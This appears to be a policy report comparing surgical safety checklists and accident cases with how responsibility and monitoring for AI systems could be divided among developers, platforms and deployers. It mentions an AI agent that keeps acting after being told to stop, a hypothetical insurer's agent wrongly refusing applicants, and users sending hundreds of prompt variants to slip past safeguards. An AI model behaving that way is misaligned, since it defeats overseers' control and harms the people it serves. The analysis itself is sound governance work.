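The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has a three-part set of rules called the Universal Protocol to prevent surgeons from performing the wrong operation or operating on the wrong patient or body part. In January 2026 the Commission moved the hospital version into a new set of goals without adding requirements, according to OR Manager (2025).

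Staff begin by verifying the patient, the procedure and the site, with the patient's help if possible. They use a standard list to check that the consent form, scans, test results and any blood or implants are ready. Under the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), the practitioner who is ultimately accountable for the procedure and will be present for it must then mark the site on the skin. That person may delegate this only in limited circumstances, to a supervised trainee or certain other clinicians who know the patient and will also be present.

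The last part is the time-out, which a designated team member starts immediately before the incision. The surgeon, anaesthetist, circulating nurse, operating room technician and anyone else taking part from the beginning must agree on who the patient is, where they will operate and what they will do. If a second procedure follows with a different surgeon, the team repeats the time-out.

The Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* for outpatient centres (2025) says that other activity should stop as far as possible, and that the procedure does not start until the team has resolved every question or concern. In principle, a technician can therefore hold up an operation by asking a question. The team has to agree before the operation goes ahead, but the rules do not say who decides that an answer is good enough. In many operating rooms, it will probably be the surgeon whose plan the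 technician questioned.

The early steps draw on different kinds of evidence, including the patient's account, the scans and the signed form. The patient's part in the first two steps matters so much because by the time-out the patient is often unconscious and can no longer correct a mistake. If the form names the wrong knee and the surgeon marked the skin from the form, five people can sincerely agree to operate on the wrong knee.

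The Joint Commission (2022) still put wrong-site surgery in the United States at about 40 cases a week. This old estimate suggests that the time-out has not ended such errors, but without a comparable figure from before the protocol, it cannot show whether they became rarer as a result. Hospitals must document that each time-out took place but can choose how much detail to include, so a record may contain only a tick.

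### The WHO checklist

The WHO's checklist includes both the count and the time-out. It has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud in three pauses.

| Pause | Who takes part | What they confirm aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | At least a nurse and the anaesthetist, with the patient if possible | Identity, operation, site and consent; allergies; the risk of a difficult airway or heavy bleeding; working equipment |
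| Before the incision | Everyone in the room | Names and roles; patient, operation and site; what each profession is worried about; antibiotics; scans on display |
| Before the patient leaves | Nurse, anaesthetist and surgeon | The operation performed; the counts; labels on specimens; faulty equipment; concerns about recovery |

One person, often the circulating nurse, coordinates these checks. The WHO says that the coordinator "can and should" keep the team from moving on until it has dealt with each step properly. It acknowledges that using this authority to stop the team may irritate colleagues, so it advises hospitals to choose the coordinator carefully.

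Who can decide to go ahead when something is missing depends on what is missing. If the anaesthetist expects trouble with the patient's airway, the anaesthetic can begin only when the anaesthetist confirms that the right equipment and help are at the bedside. If there is no working pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, the surgeon and anaesthetist should consider postponing, and in an emergency the whole team should agree before doing without it. If essential scans are missing, the surgeon alone decides whether to proceed. Alberta Health Services adds a general exception for critical emergencies, in which the most responsible practitioner may skip sections of the checklist if the delay would be more dangerous.

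This mostly gives the decision to whoever knows most about the danger, but the rule on scans is weaker because it lets surgeons waive a check on their own preparation.

The best items on the list bring together things that different people know. The coordinator asks the anaesthetist about allergies and must mention any that the anaesthetist doesn't know about. In *Yorston*, the intern who remembered the patient's penicillin allergy was standing at the operating room door. The list also covers blood loss twice. Surgeons do not always tell colleagues how much bleeding they expect, so an anaesthetist who doesn't know should ask before the operation, and the surgeon then gives everyone an estimate before the incision. The second check is worth having because the information comes from the surgeon rather than the anaesthetist.

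The WHO wants each pause to take no more than a minute and warns that the checklist will probably work far less well if teams only fill it in on paper. A team can tick every box without stopping to talk, and senior staff can discourage the conversation. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* cites earlier research in which the most common obstacle was resistance from individual team members, particularly senior doctors.

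### What happened to patients

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), the study that made the checklist famous, had no control group. It compared 3,733 patients at eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania, with 3,955 patients treated after the hospitals introduced the checklist. The proportion of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths fell by almost half.

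Ontario provided a much larger test when its health ministry decided to publish how often each hospital used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals, covering about 216,000 procedures. The complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. The small fall in deaths could easily have been due to chance.

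The US health system for veterans introduced a more demanding programme of team training. Each hospital prepared for two months and then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They practised challenging one another over safety risks and learned to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, guided by a checklist. Trainers followed up by telephone for a year. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 trained hospitals with 34 that had not yet been trained.

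The Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* describes a twelve-step programme for introducing the WHO checklist, which was open to every hospital in the state. Fourteen hospitals completed it. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) evaluates the programme, and Mathias (2017) gives the death rates for those fourteen hospitals and the state's other 44.

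| Source | Hospitals | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8, worldwide | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Neily and colleagues | 74 trained, US veterans | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| | 34 not yet trained | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mathias | 14 that completed the programme, South Carolina | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| | 44 others | 3.50% | 3.71% |

The levels cannot be compared between studies because the studies covered different operations and patients. In Ontario, for example, about 60% of the patients went home the same day and a fifth of the procedures were eye operations.

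### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is that the Ontario hospitals had less to gain. The clearest improvement in the eight-hospital study came in poorer countries, where deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which may have been chance. Before the study, one hospital did not count sponges and gave antibiotics at the right time to only 30% of the patients who needed them. Afterwards, it counted sponges in 92% of operations and gave antibiotics at the right time to 96%, and its complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. A hospital that already did these things could not improve as much by adopting a checklist.

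But at another of the eight hospitals, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though the share of patients who received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked stayed at 94%. The introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, may have helped. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, but this is only partly reassuring because the teams knew about the study either way.

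Ontario's hospitals may also have recorded checks that staff had not done. After June 2010 they reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but the figures were their own and the ministry was publishing them. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubts that real use was so high. When a Dutch hospital made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it fully for only 39% of operations. Urbach and colleagues report that the odds of death there fell by 77% among patients with a full checklist and did not fall among those with a partial one. Most of that difference is probably due to which patients got the full checklist. Teams have less time to complete it when a patient is dying, so patients with incomplete checklists will tend to have worse outcomes even if the checklist has no effect.

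Gawande, one of the checklist's designers, has said that checklists won't save lives if teams "treat them as just ticking a box" (Medical Xpress, 2017). This is plausible, but it makes the checklist hard to test, because supporters can blame any disappointing result on poor use. Ontario did more than hand out forms, since 97 of its 101 hospitals had an educational programme or other special effort to introduce the checklist. The province did not, however, require formal team training.

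The veterans' hospitals seem to provide the best evidence that training makes the difference, but it is not conclusive. Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and 7% in the others, and each additional three months in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 procedures. However, the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, and both groups finished at 14 per 1,000. Some of the larger fall may have happened without training, because hospitals tend to improve after an unusually bad year. Neily and colleagues allowed for this by comparing hospitals that had similar death rates and other characteristics at the start, and still found that deaths fell about 50% more with training. But the order of training was not random, because it depended partly on which hospitals their directors thought were ready.

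Self-selection is a bigger problem in South Carolina. A hospital that finishes twelve voluntary steps probably has determined managers and cooperative surgeons, who might have reduced deaths anyway. The 44 others include any hospital that began the programme and gave up. The 22% reduction is relative to those 44 hospitals, where deaths rose. In the fourteen that finished, deaths fell by about 16%.

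Training does not always reduce deaths, either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study by Tillman and colleagues in which staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate went from 0.9% to 1.0%, though infections after bowel surgery halved. The study had fewer than 7,000 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on deaths. The 13 studies in a later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, were all before-and-after or other observational comparisons.

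Most of this evidence is consistent with a modest benefit. The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a halving of the odds is very unlikely in hospitals of that kind, but a smaller benefit is possible. The results also show that a high compliance rate can be uninformative. A regulator that asked AI companies only whether they had carried out a required check might find reported compliance close to 100% and learn almost nothing about whether anyone had examined the system.

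### Who dares to stop an operation

A nurse who is allowed to stop the team from proceeding still has to contradict a surgeon in front of colleagues. In 2014 Salazar and colleagues ran a randomised trial of how much the surgeon's manner affects whether people speak up. Medical students assisted at a simulated operation with a surgeon who either encouraged them to speak up or discouraged them from doing so, and who later made a deliberate mistake. Those with the encouraging surgeon were much more likely to object, although both groups were equally free to do so and only the surgeon's behaviour differed. The students were in a similar position to the junior intern in *Yorston*, but the result may not apply to experienced nurses in a real operation.

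Silence is also common outside simulations. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* reports a survey of health trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, 771 of whom had worked with patients. In the previous month, 88% had worried about a patient's safety and 69% had stopped a colleague from making an error. More than a third had kept quiet in a risky situation. Many must have done both, so a trainee who speaks up one day may stay silent on another.

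People who do speak up may be too indirect. In *Facing hierarchy*, eight trainee obstetricians faced a supervisor who made a dangerous decision during a simulated birth. One of their strategies was to report only the clinical facts, which left the supervisor to notice the mistake. Another was to select and present the facts to sway the supervisor. Neither strategy tells the supervisor to stop, and a supervisor under pressure could miss both.

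Few people now openly defend the old hierarchy, but practice seems to have changed less than opinion. In a 2026 survey of trainee anaesthetists, *The role of communication in the operating theatre*, about 91% rejected the idea that junior staff should not question senior colleagues' decisions. But 84% said their hospital did not hold regular debriefings, and nearly half said the people in charge did not usually explain their plans aloud and check that others had understood.

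Training can have the same weakness. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes an experiment in which new doctors watched videos of senior colleagues recalling how hard they had found it to be assertive. The new doctors became more positive about speaking up to seniors, but did not do so significantly more in practical exercises. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a 2014 review, however, found two studies in which trainees did speak up more after training. It also concluded that people consider whether speaking up will do any good, as well as whether it is safe. A nurse who feels safe speaking up may still stop giving warnings if the surgeon always dismisses them.

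Briefings may help with both concerns. In *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, a before-and-after study from October 2026, surgeons paused during operations to brief the team. Scrub technicians, anaesthetists and circulating nurses then reported finding it easier to speak up. Trainee surgeons had rated it as easy from the start, and their ratings did not change. Anaesthetists and circulating nurses found it harder to speak up in difficult operations, when a warning is likely to matter most, and there was no sign that the briefings narrowed that gap.

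Hospitals can make speaking up less risky. The Joint Commission requires hospital leaders to let staff report failures without fear of retaliation, to define unacceptable behaviour in a code of conduct, and to deal with people who break it. A surgeon who bullies a nurse for stopping an operation therefore answers to an employer or a hospital board. A software firm that tells an insurer to switch off its AI agent may have no such protection and risks losing the contract.

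## The case for and against making one company responsible for an AI system

Making one company responsible for an AI system would be simpler than dividing duties among several. Victims would know whom to sue, and no company could assume that another was keeping watch. Most courts have abandoned a similar rule that made surgeons liable for mistakes by anyone in the operating room. The idea still has serious supporters in AI, who disagree about whether the developer or the deployer should be responsible. Others would give each company duties that fit its role.

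These proposals concern both who pays for harm and who prevents it. Prevention depends on whether the responsible company can notice a failure and stop it.

### The developer

Developers know their models best, and large developers have money. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites economic research in which developers tend to be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. A business that uses a model can also prevent some accidents, but fewer as the model becomes more autonomous or as the gap between the developer's knowledge and the user's grows.

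Trout's proposal borrows from the liability rules for nuclear power. Under treaties such as the Paris Convention, the company that runs a reactor must pay for an accident even if nobody proves it was at fault, and all claims go to that company. Lawyers call this channelling. A farmer with contaminated land doesn't have to find out whether a valve maker, a contractor or an engineer made the mistake. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris system has three layers of cover: at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million of national cover and €300 million backed by several states together. The United States caps liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says the American cap should get money to victims quickly but does nothing to limit the damage an accident can do.

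Trout would apply a similar system to the developers of the most advanced models, but only for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be:

- strict, so that victims need not prove carelessness
- exclusive, so that nobody else in the chain has to pay them
- limited by a cap, so that insurers can afford to cover it.

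The developer would also have to buy insurance, because a large enough disaster would bankrupt it. Threatening a company with damages it could never pay does not make it more careful, a problem that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also raises about frontier AI companies. Trout adds that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. An insurer would charge them in advance for the risk, regardless of their own estimate of it.

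Insurers would also have reasons to inspect developers. Nuclear insurers send specialist engineers into plants. One insurer, jointly owned by the power companies, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. When one power company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. This may be the most useful part of the nuclear precedent for AI, because the outside inspectors had a way to make managers act.

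However, channelling makes the company that runs a nuclear plant pay, not the one that designed the reactor. The company that runs the plant watches the reactor every day and can shut it down. A lab that serves its model from its own computers is in a similar position, but a lab that has released open weights is more like a reactor designer after the sale, so in that case the nuclear precedent would seem to point to the deployer. Trout's choice of the developer therefore depends on the economic research, and the nuclear precedent mainly supports the insurance.

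It would also be hard to decide which events count. Trout suggests criteria such as the size of the loss, the type of technical failure or damage to critical infrastructure, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident. The health insurer's wrongful refusals would probably not qualify, so other rules would have to cover them. Extending the developer's liability to such cases might get applicants compensated, but it would not have ended the refusals much sooner. The lab could have withdrawn its update, but it may never have seen any of the refusals. Similarly, Kaplan, the surgeon in the Rockwell case, could have ordered the anaesthetist to stop but did not know about the injection.

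### The deployer

One argument for making the deployer responsible is that it decides whether to use the system and what to use it for. It also deals with the people affected, hears their complaints, and can return the work to staff. Banks are already directly liable for failures and biases in the AI they use, so they negotiate specific terms with developers, according to Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1*. The paper reports on a discussion that the research body AI Singapore held with people from industry, government and universities. A deployer with bargaining power can thus pass some duties back to developers by contract, but a small one may have to accept the developer's terms or go without the system.

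The more a developer's design choices shape the final product, and the less anyone else can know about those choices, the stronger the case for holding the developer liable. One useful comparison from the discussion is therefore whether a model is more like a raw material or a manufactured component. Another analogy from the same meeting compares developers to universities, which train graduates but do not answer for what they do afterwards. This analogy is weaker and too kind to developers, because a faulty model can repeat the same mistake at every company that uses it, and a developer can repair a model in a way that a university cannot repair a graduate.

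*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) holds designers responsible for how an AI system performs, but holds the treating doctor responsible for acting on its output, possibly even when the AI did something unexpected. The reasoning is that doctors always have to decide on the information they have, and that no current AI system is the kind of agent that could take the blame. This is convincing when a doctor can compare a suggested diagnosis with the patient's symptoms and test results, but less so when the AI has found a pattern that the doctor cannot check.

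Deployers have more control than developers, but only within their own business. The health insurer could have turned its agent off at any time. But it might still have taken weeks to notice a slight rise in refusals, and it could have done nothing for other insurers' applicants.

### Duties that follow role

BSA, a trade association of software companies, argues that each company's duties should match what it knows and can do. In *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, it says developers know how they built a model but usually not how customers use it. Integrators, which build the model into a product and may fine-tune it, know what they changed. Deployers know how they use the product but not how the developer trained the model. BSA compares this with privacy law, which gives different duties to the company that decides why to use personal data and the company that handles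 the data on that company's behalf.

BSA, whose members sell software, says the deployer is best placed to organise human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints. This would leave most of the monitoring to the members' customers, which benefits the members. BSA doesn't say who should stop a faulty system. Its description of what each company knows is fair, and Reed and colleagues reached a similar one. But what a developer knows depends partly on its own contracts and products, so if duties go only to companies that know about failures, a developer has a reason not to collect reports of them.

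Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an article in the law journal *SCRIPTed*, uses four principles to allocate duties.

| Principle | Who should have the duty | What this gives the developer | What this gives the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Whoever decides how the system works or who uses it | Training data, model design, built-in safeguards | Choice of task, quality of inputs, human checks |
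| Foreseeability | Whoever can reasonably predict the harm | General risks, such as help with writing malware | Risks of the particular use, such as doctors trusting it too much |
| Benefit | Whoever profits | A share of the cost of reducing risk | Spending some of its savings on training and monitoring |
| Capability | Whoever has the skill, money and access | Large-scale testing and repairs to the model | Tests on its own patients or customers, and suspending use |

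Teichmann's version is more balanced than BSA's and deals sensibly with small companies. A start-up that fine-tunes an open model for a narrow purpose could document the model's limits and test it for that purpose, while the developer remained responsible for deeper repairs. When it is unclear whether the developer or the fine-tuner should fix a fault, Teichmann would ask who controls that part of the model and can fix it.

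It is easier to decide who is at fault once someone has found the cause. While the health insurer's agent is still refusing people, nobody knows whether the problem came from the lab's update, the software firm's fine-tuning or the combination, so somebody has to stop the agent before the companies know whose fault it is.

The principles can also conflict. Teichmann accepts lighter duties for developers of open models because they no longer control how people use them. But such a developer may still be the company best able to find a dangerous flaw, and it chose to give up control when it released the weights. Teichmann doesn't rank the principles, so a regulator would have to rank them. Neither BSA nor Teichmann gives the platform provider a separate role, although the provider may be able to withdraw a model from many deployers at once.

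### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the driving system, fitted it to a Volvo and hired Rafaela Vasquez to sit in the driver's seat and take over if the system failed, so the company was both developer and deployer.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates the causes of accidents but does not decide legal fault, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

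- The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and forgot her earlier positions each time the label changed. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crossing.
- With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard if a crash had become unavoidable.
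- Vasquez looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She had streamed a television programme on her phone throughout the trip and looked down for nearly a third of it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But her lawyers said she had been looking at a work phone that showed messages from Uber staff while the programme played on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

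But Uber had removed almost every other safeguard. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking in case its radar and Uber's interfered with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber's test cars had also carried a second employee to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars, which meant Vasquez had to look away from the road now and then to use a tablet. Cameras filmed the drivers, and in less than a year Uber had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of Vasquez.

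Uber had plenty of warning that its system needed those safeguards. Its drivers routinely encountered people crossing the road outside crosswalks, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents, most of them minor, involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. The NTSB also cited research showing that people are very poor at watching for failures in automated systems and get worse as failures become rarer.

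Arizona could have intervened too. It required no application from companies that tested with a driver on board, and according to IEEE Spectrum, state agencies had collected no safety information from them. Eight days after the crash, the governor had Uber's tests suspended, so the state had the power to stop them. When the NTSB finished its report 20 months after the crash, other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

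Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision on charges to Yavapai County. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The prosecutor in her case told the judge that she had had "one job and one job only", but the NTSB's account of the tablet and the missing colleague suggests that she had more than one.

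Vasquez could have prevented Herzberg's death in the last few seconds, but Uber could have done so at any time in the preceding months by making the changes it made later. It put a second employee back in the car, left the Volvo's braking on and let any employee ask for a suspension of testing. In Uber's simulation, the improved software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash.

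### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Elish (2019) discussed the crash in *Moral Crumple Zones*, before prosecutors had charged Vasquez. The front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can similarly protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame, despite having had limited control.

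Elish's clearest example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument in the control room showed this. The staff thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. The press blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

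The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is less clear-cut. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, which Airbus already knew could happen, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They had enough time and information to recover. But neither of the two at the controls could feel the other's stick movements, and one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

Blame sometimes falls on the machine rather than the person nearest to it. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered nothing. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses, and that investigators had worked for months before the public heard about them. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault.

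Elish chose a handful of famous accidents and studied public blame, not legal liability, so the article cannot show how often this happens. Vasquez is an imperfect example because she had a brake pedal and enough time to use it, but she was partly a crumple zone because Uber had decided how much would depend on her attention. The captain of the ship doctrine held the most senior person in the room liable, whereas a crumple zone is often a junior employee, but in both cases people treat the formal power to intervene as real control.

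A *liability sink* is the legal counterpart of the moral crumple zone. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a concern that clinicians will end up liable for harm that AI tools helped to cause. One study it cites advised health services to use only tools that present information, not ones that recommend a decision, until lawmakers revise product liability for AI.

*Explainability matters* (2025) says that the manufacturer's liability is smaller as long as a human user is in control. A manufacturer may therefore want a doctor to approve every decision, even if the doctor has no time to examine it. The paper also says that, from a purely legal point of view, following the machine's recommendation appears safer for the doctor. Doctors would then be liable because they could overrule the machine, even though they had a legal reason not to.

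If the deployer is to be held responsible, the duty should fall on the organisation rather than the human operator. A doctor halfway through a shift can't add a second reader, allow more time for each case or stop the hospital from using a tool, but the hospital's management can do all three.

### Paying without control

Supporters of a single responsible company can reply that victims need someone to pay, whether or not that company could have prevented the harm, and this is a good argument about compensation. Herzberg's family had one obvious company to claim from, and *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes that Uber settled with them quickly. An applicant refused by the health insurer's agent cannot be expected to find out whether the lab or the software firm caused the error. She should be able to claim from the insurer, the only company in the chain she has dealt with, and leave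 it to recover the money from its suppliers.

Making one company pay for harm does not mean that only that company should have a duty to monitor or halt the system. In nuclear power, one company pays, but insurers and the industry's own institute also inspect the plants. Exclusive liability also disadvantages victims. Under Trout's scheme, they could not claim from a deployer that had seen the failure and carried on, and they would bear losses above the cap unless the government paid. A law of this kind would need separate penalties for deployers that ignored warning signs.

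## What each company in the chain can monitor

A deployer can respond only to the warning signs it receives, and many go to another company or to nobody. When the health insurer's AI agent starts wrongly refusing applicants, the evidence includes the applications it reads, the decisions it writes, the complaints that follow and, months later, the hospital bills of people who went without cover. Who holds this evidence depends partly on whether the model runs on the developer's computers, on a cloud platform or, as open weights, on the insurer's own machines.

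### Who sees which signal

The table assumes ordinary terms, under which the company running the model keeps customers' requests for a while. Prompts are the model's inputs, and outputs are its responses. Account patterns are visible only across many requests, such as one customer sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question.

| Signal | Developer's own interface | Cloud platform | Open weights | When the fine-tuner sees it too |
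|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Deployer, developer | Deployer, platform, occasionally developer | Deployer | If it runs the service for the deployer |
| Outputs | Deployer, developer | Deployer, platform, occasionally developer | Deployer | If it runs the service for the deployer |
| Actions taken through tools | Deployer; developer sees the model's request | Deployer; platform sees the model's request | Deployer | If its software carries them out |
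| Account patterns | Developer, across its direct customers | Platform, across its own customers | Nobody beyond a single deployer | Across its own customers |
| Complaints | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | If the deployer passes them on |
| Real-world outcomes | Deployer, late and in part | Deployer, late and in part | Deployer, late and in part | If the deployer passes them on |

A developer sees tool actions only from the model's side. If the agent asks to mark an application as refused, the request passes through the developer's computers, but the change happens in the insurer's database. OpenAI warns customers that when a model sends data to a third party's tool server, the third party's retention policy applies. So if an agent looks up a diagnosis in an outside database, the database's operator may hold useful records that nobody thinks to request.

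The software firm sees live requests if they pass through its account. If it only delivers the fine-tuned model, it has only its own test results and whatever the insurer reports. The developer may also hold evidence of the fine-tuning. OpenAI, for example, keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning job records until someone deletes them, and a zero-retention agreement cannot cover either. An investigator could later use them to check what the firm had trained the model to do.

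Complaints and outcomes stay with the deployer however the model reaches it, and they matter most in the insurer's case. An application that mentions a past illness and a letter refusing cover both look normal. The fault becomes visible when someone compares the decision with the applicant's actual health, and only the insurer can do that routinely.

### How long developers keep records

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories such as harmful and harmless. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic normally deletes what business customers send through its interface and the model's responses within 30 days, with exceptions for legal requirements and for enforcing its rules. As of late 2025, Anthropic kept content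 that broke those rules for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven.

Some customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's responses after processing them. The developer's software can still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even under these agreements. But the developer can't go back and compare one request with another. OpenAI's terms also make the customer responsible for ensuring that its own users follow OpenAI's policies.

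Some misuse looks harmless one request at a time, so a company that can no longer compare requests may miss it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Spying and extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests. OpenAI adds a risk from the model itself, that an agent keeps acting after someone has told it to stop.

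In June 2026, Anthropic therefore began requiring that conversations with its most capable models be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers those models. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read these conversations. If software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports complaints from businesses that the retention rule made the models hard to use with sensitive information. The title overstates the change. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Eligible customers can use the model without retention for internal business applications until Anthropic introduces a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage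 they control.

All this monitoring is designed to catch misuse, but the insurer's wrongful refusals break no usage policy. A classifier that looks for hackers is therefore unlikely to flag them, however long the lab keeps its records. If an applicant learns of the mistake from a hospital bill two months later, the lab will probably have deleted its copy of her case, because it keeps records for only thirty days. Unless the law requires someone else to keep logs, the insurer may have the only record of what the agent read.

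### What cloud platforms pass back

A cloud platform can keep its customers' prompts from the developer even when the developer requires that a person review them. The June 2026 version of *Data retention*, terms from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, required customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 on the Bedrock service to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Under the November version, AWS keeps them for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, but Anthropic doesn't receive them. Anthropic still requires human review for access to the model, but AWS now carries it out.

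Amazon's customers can also get Claude through a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data. Two insurers could therefore use the same model through the same cloud company, with AWS monitoring one and Anthropic monitoring the other. On Google's cloud, retained data stays with Google.

Microsoft's service for OpenAI models has worked much like Bedrock. Microsoft kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and OpenAI could not access them, according to a Microsoft employee's answer to a customer (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). If the software flags a possible violation, Microsoft staff may review a sample, according to a post on Microsoft Tech Community. Approved customers can opt out of storage and human review, though Microsoft has warned that it may then detect abuse less accurately. It still notifies these customers of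 suspected abuse and tells them to be ready to respond to avoid an interruption in service.

These arrangements protect customers, but they divide the evidence among several companies. If someone splits 300 versions of a forbidden prompt evenly among three companies, each sees only 100. The developer may also be the company most likely to recognise strange behaviour in its own model, whereas reviewers at AWS handle models from many developers, few of which AWS built. The terms restrict the sharing of content, so a platform could still tell a developer that, for example, a new version had started ignoring instructions to stop, without forwarding any prompts. An agreement to do this would reduce customers' privacy only a little.

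### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of a company's view its "accountability horizon". A company knows the firms it has contracts with but rarely sees past them. The insurer deals with the software firm and perhaps the cloud platform, but it may not know which lab trained the model, or that the lab changed it last month. The lab knows when it released the update, but its customer is the software firm or the platform, and it may never have heard of the insurer.

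An applicant's complaint therefore has to pass through several companies before it reaches anyone who can repair the model, and each may decide it isn't worth forwarding. If the insurer forwards half of the complaints that involve the agent, and the software firm forwards half of those, the lab receives a quarter of them. They also arrive late, and probably without the medical details that would explain the fault.

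Outsiders can't easily reconstruct the chain either. Cen and colleagues' map, for example, leaves out private deals, so a regulator would probably have to ask for the contracts to trace any one insurer's chain. They say that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations produce a system jointly, and that mapping the links is a first step towards fixing this.

The horizon also hides faults that would be obvious if companies pooled their figures. Suppose the insurer receives 200 applications a week and normally refuses 10% of them, or 20. Chance alone moves this number up and down, with a standard deviation of

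√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2

The lab's update then raises the refusal rate to 12%. The insurer sees 24 refusals, which looks like an ordinary week. At the old rate, twenty insurers of the same size would together expect 400 refusals, with a standard deviation of about 19. If the update affects them all equally, they will have 480, which is more than four standard deviations above the expected number and would almost never happen by chance. A single insurer would need about 20 weeks to collect as much evidence.

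If all twenty insurers are customers of the same software firm, that firm is the obvious one to add up the numbers. If they use different fine-tuners, the only company they have in common may be the lab or the platform, which would have to ask for the figures. A weekly count of decisions and refusals from each insurer would be enough, so it would not need to see any applications.

### Privacy and trade secrets

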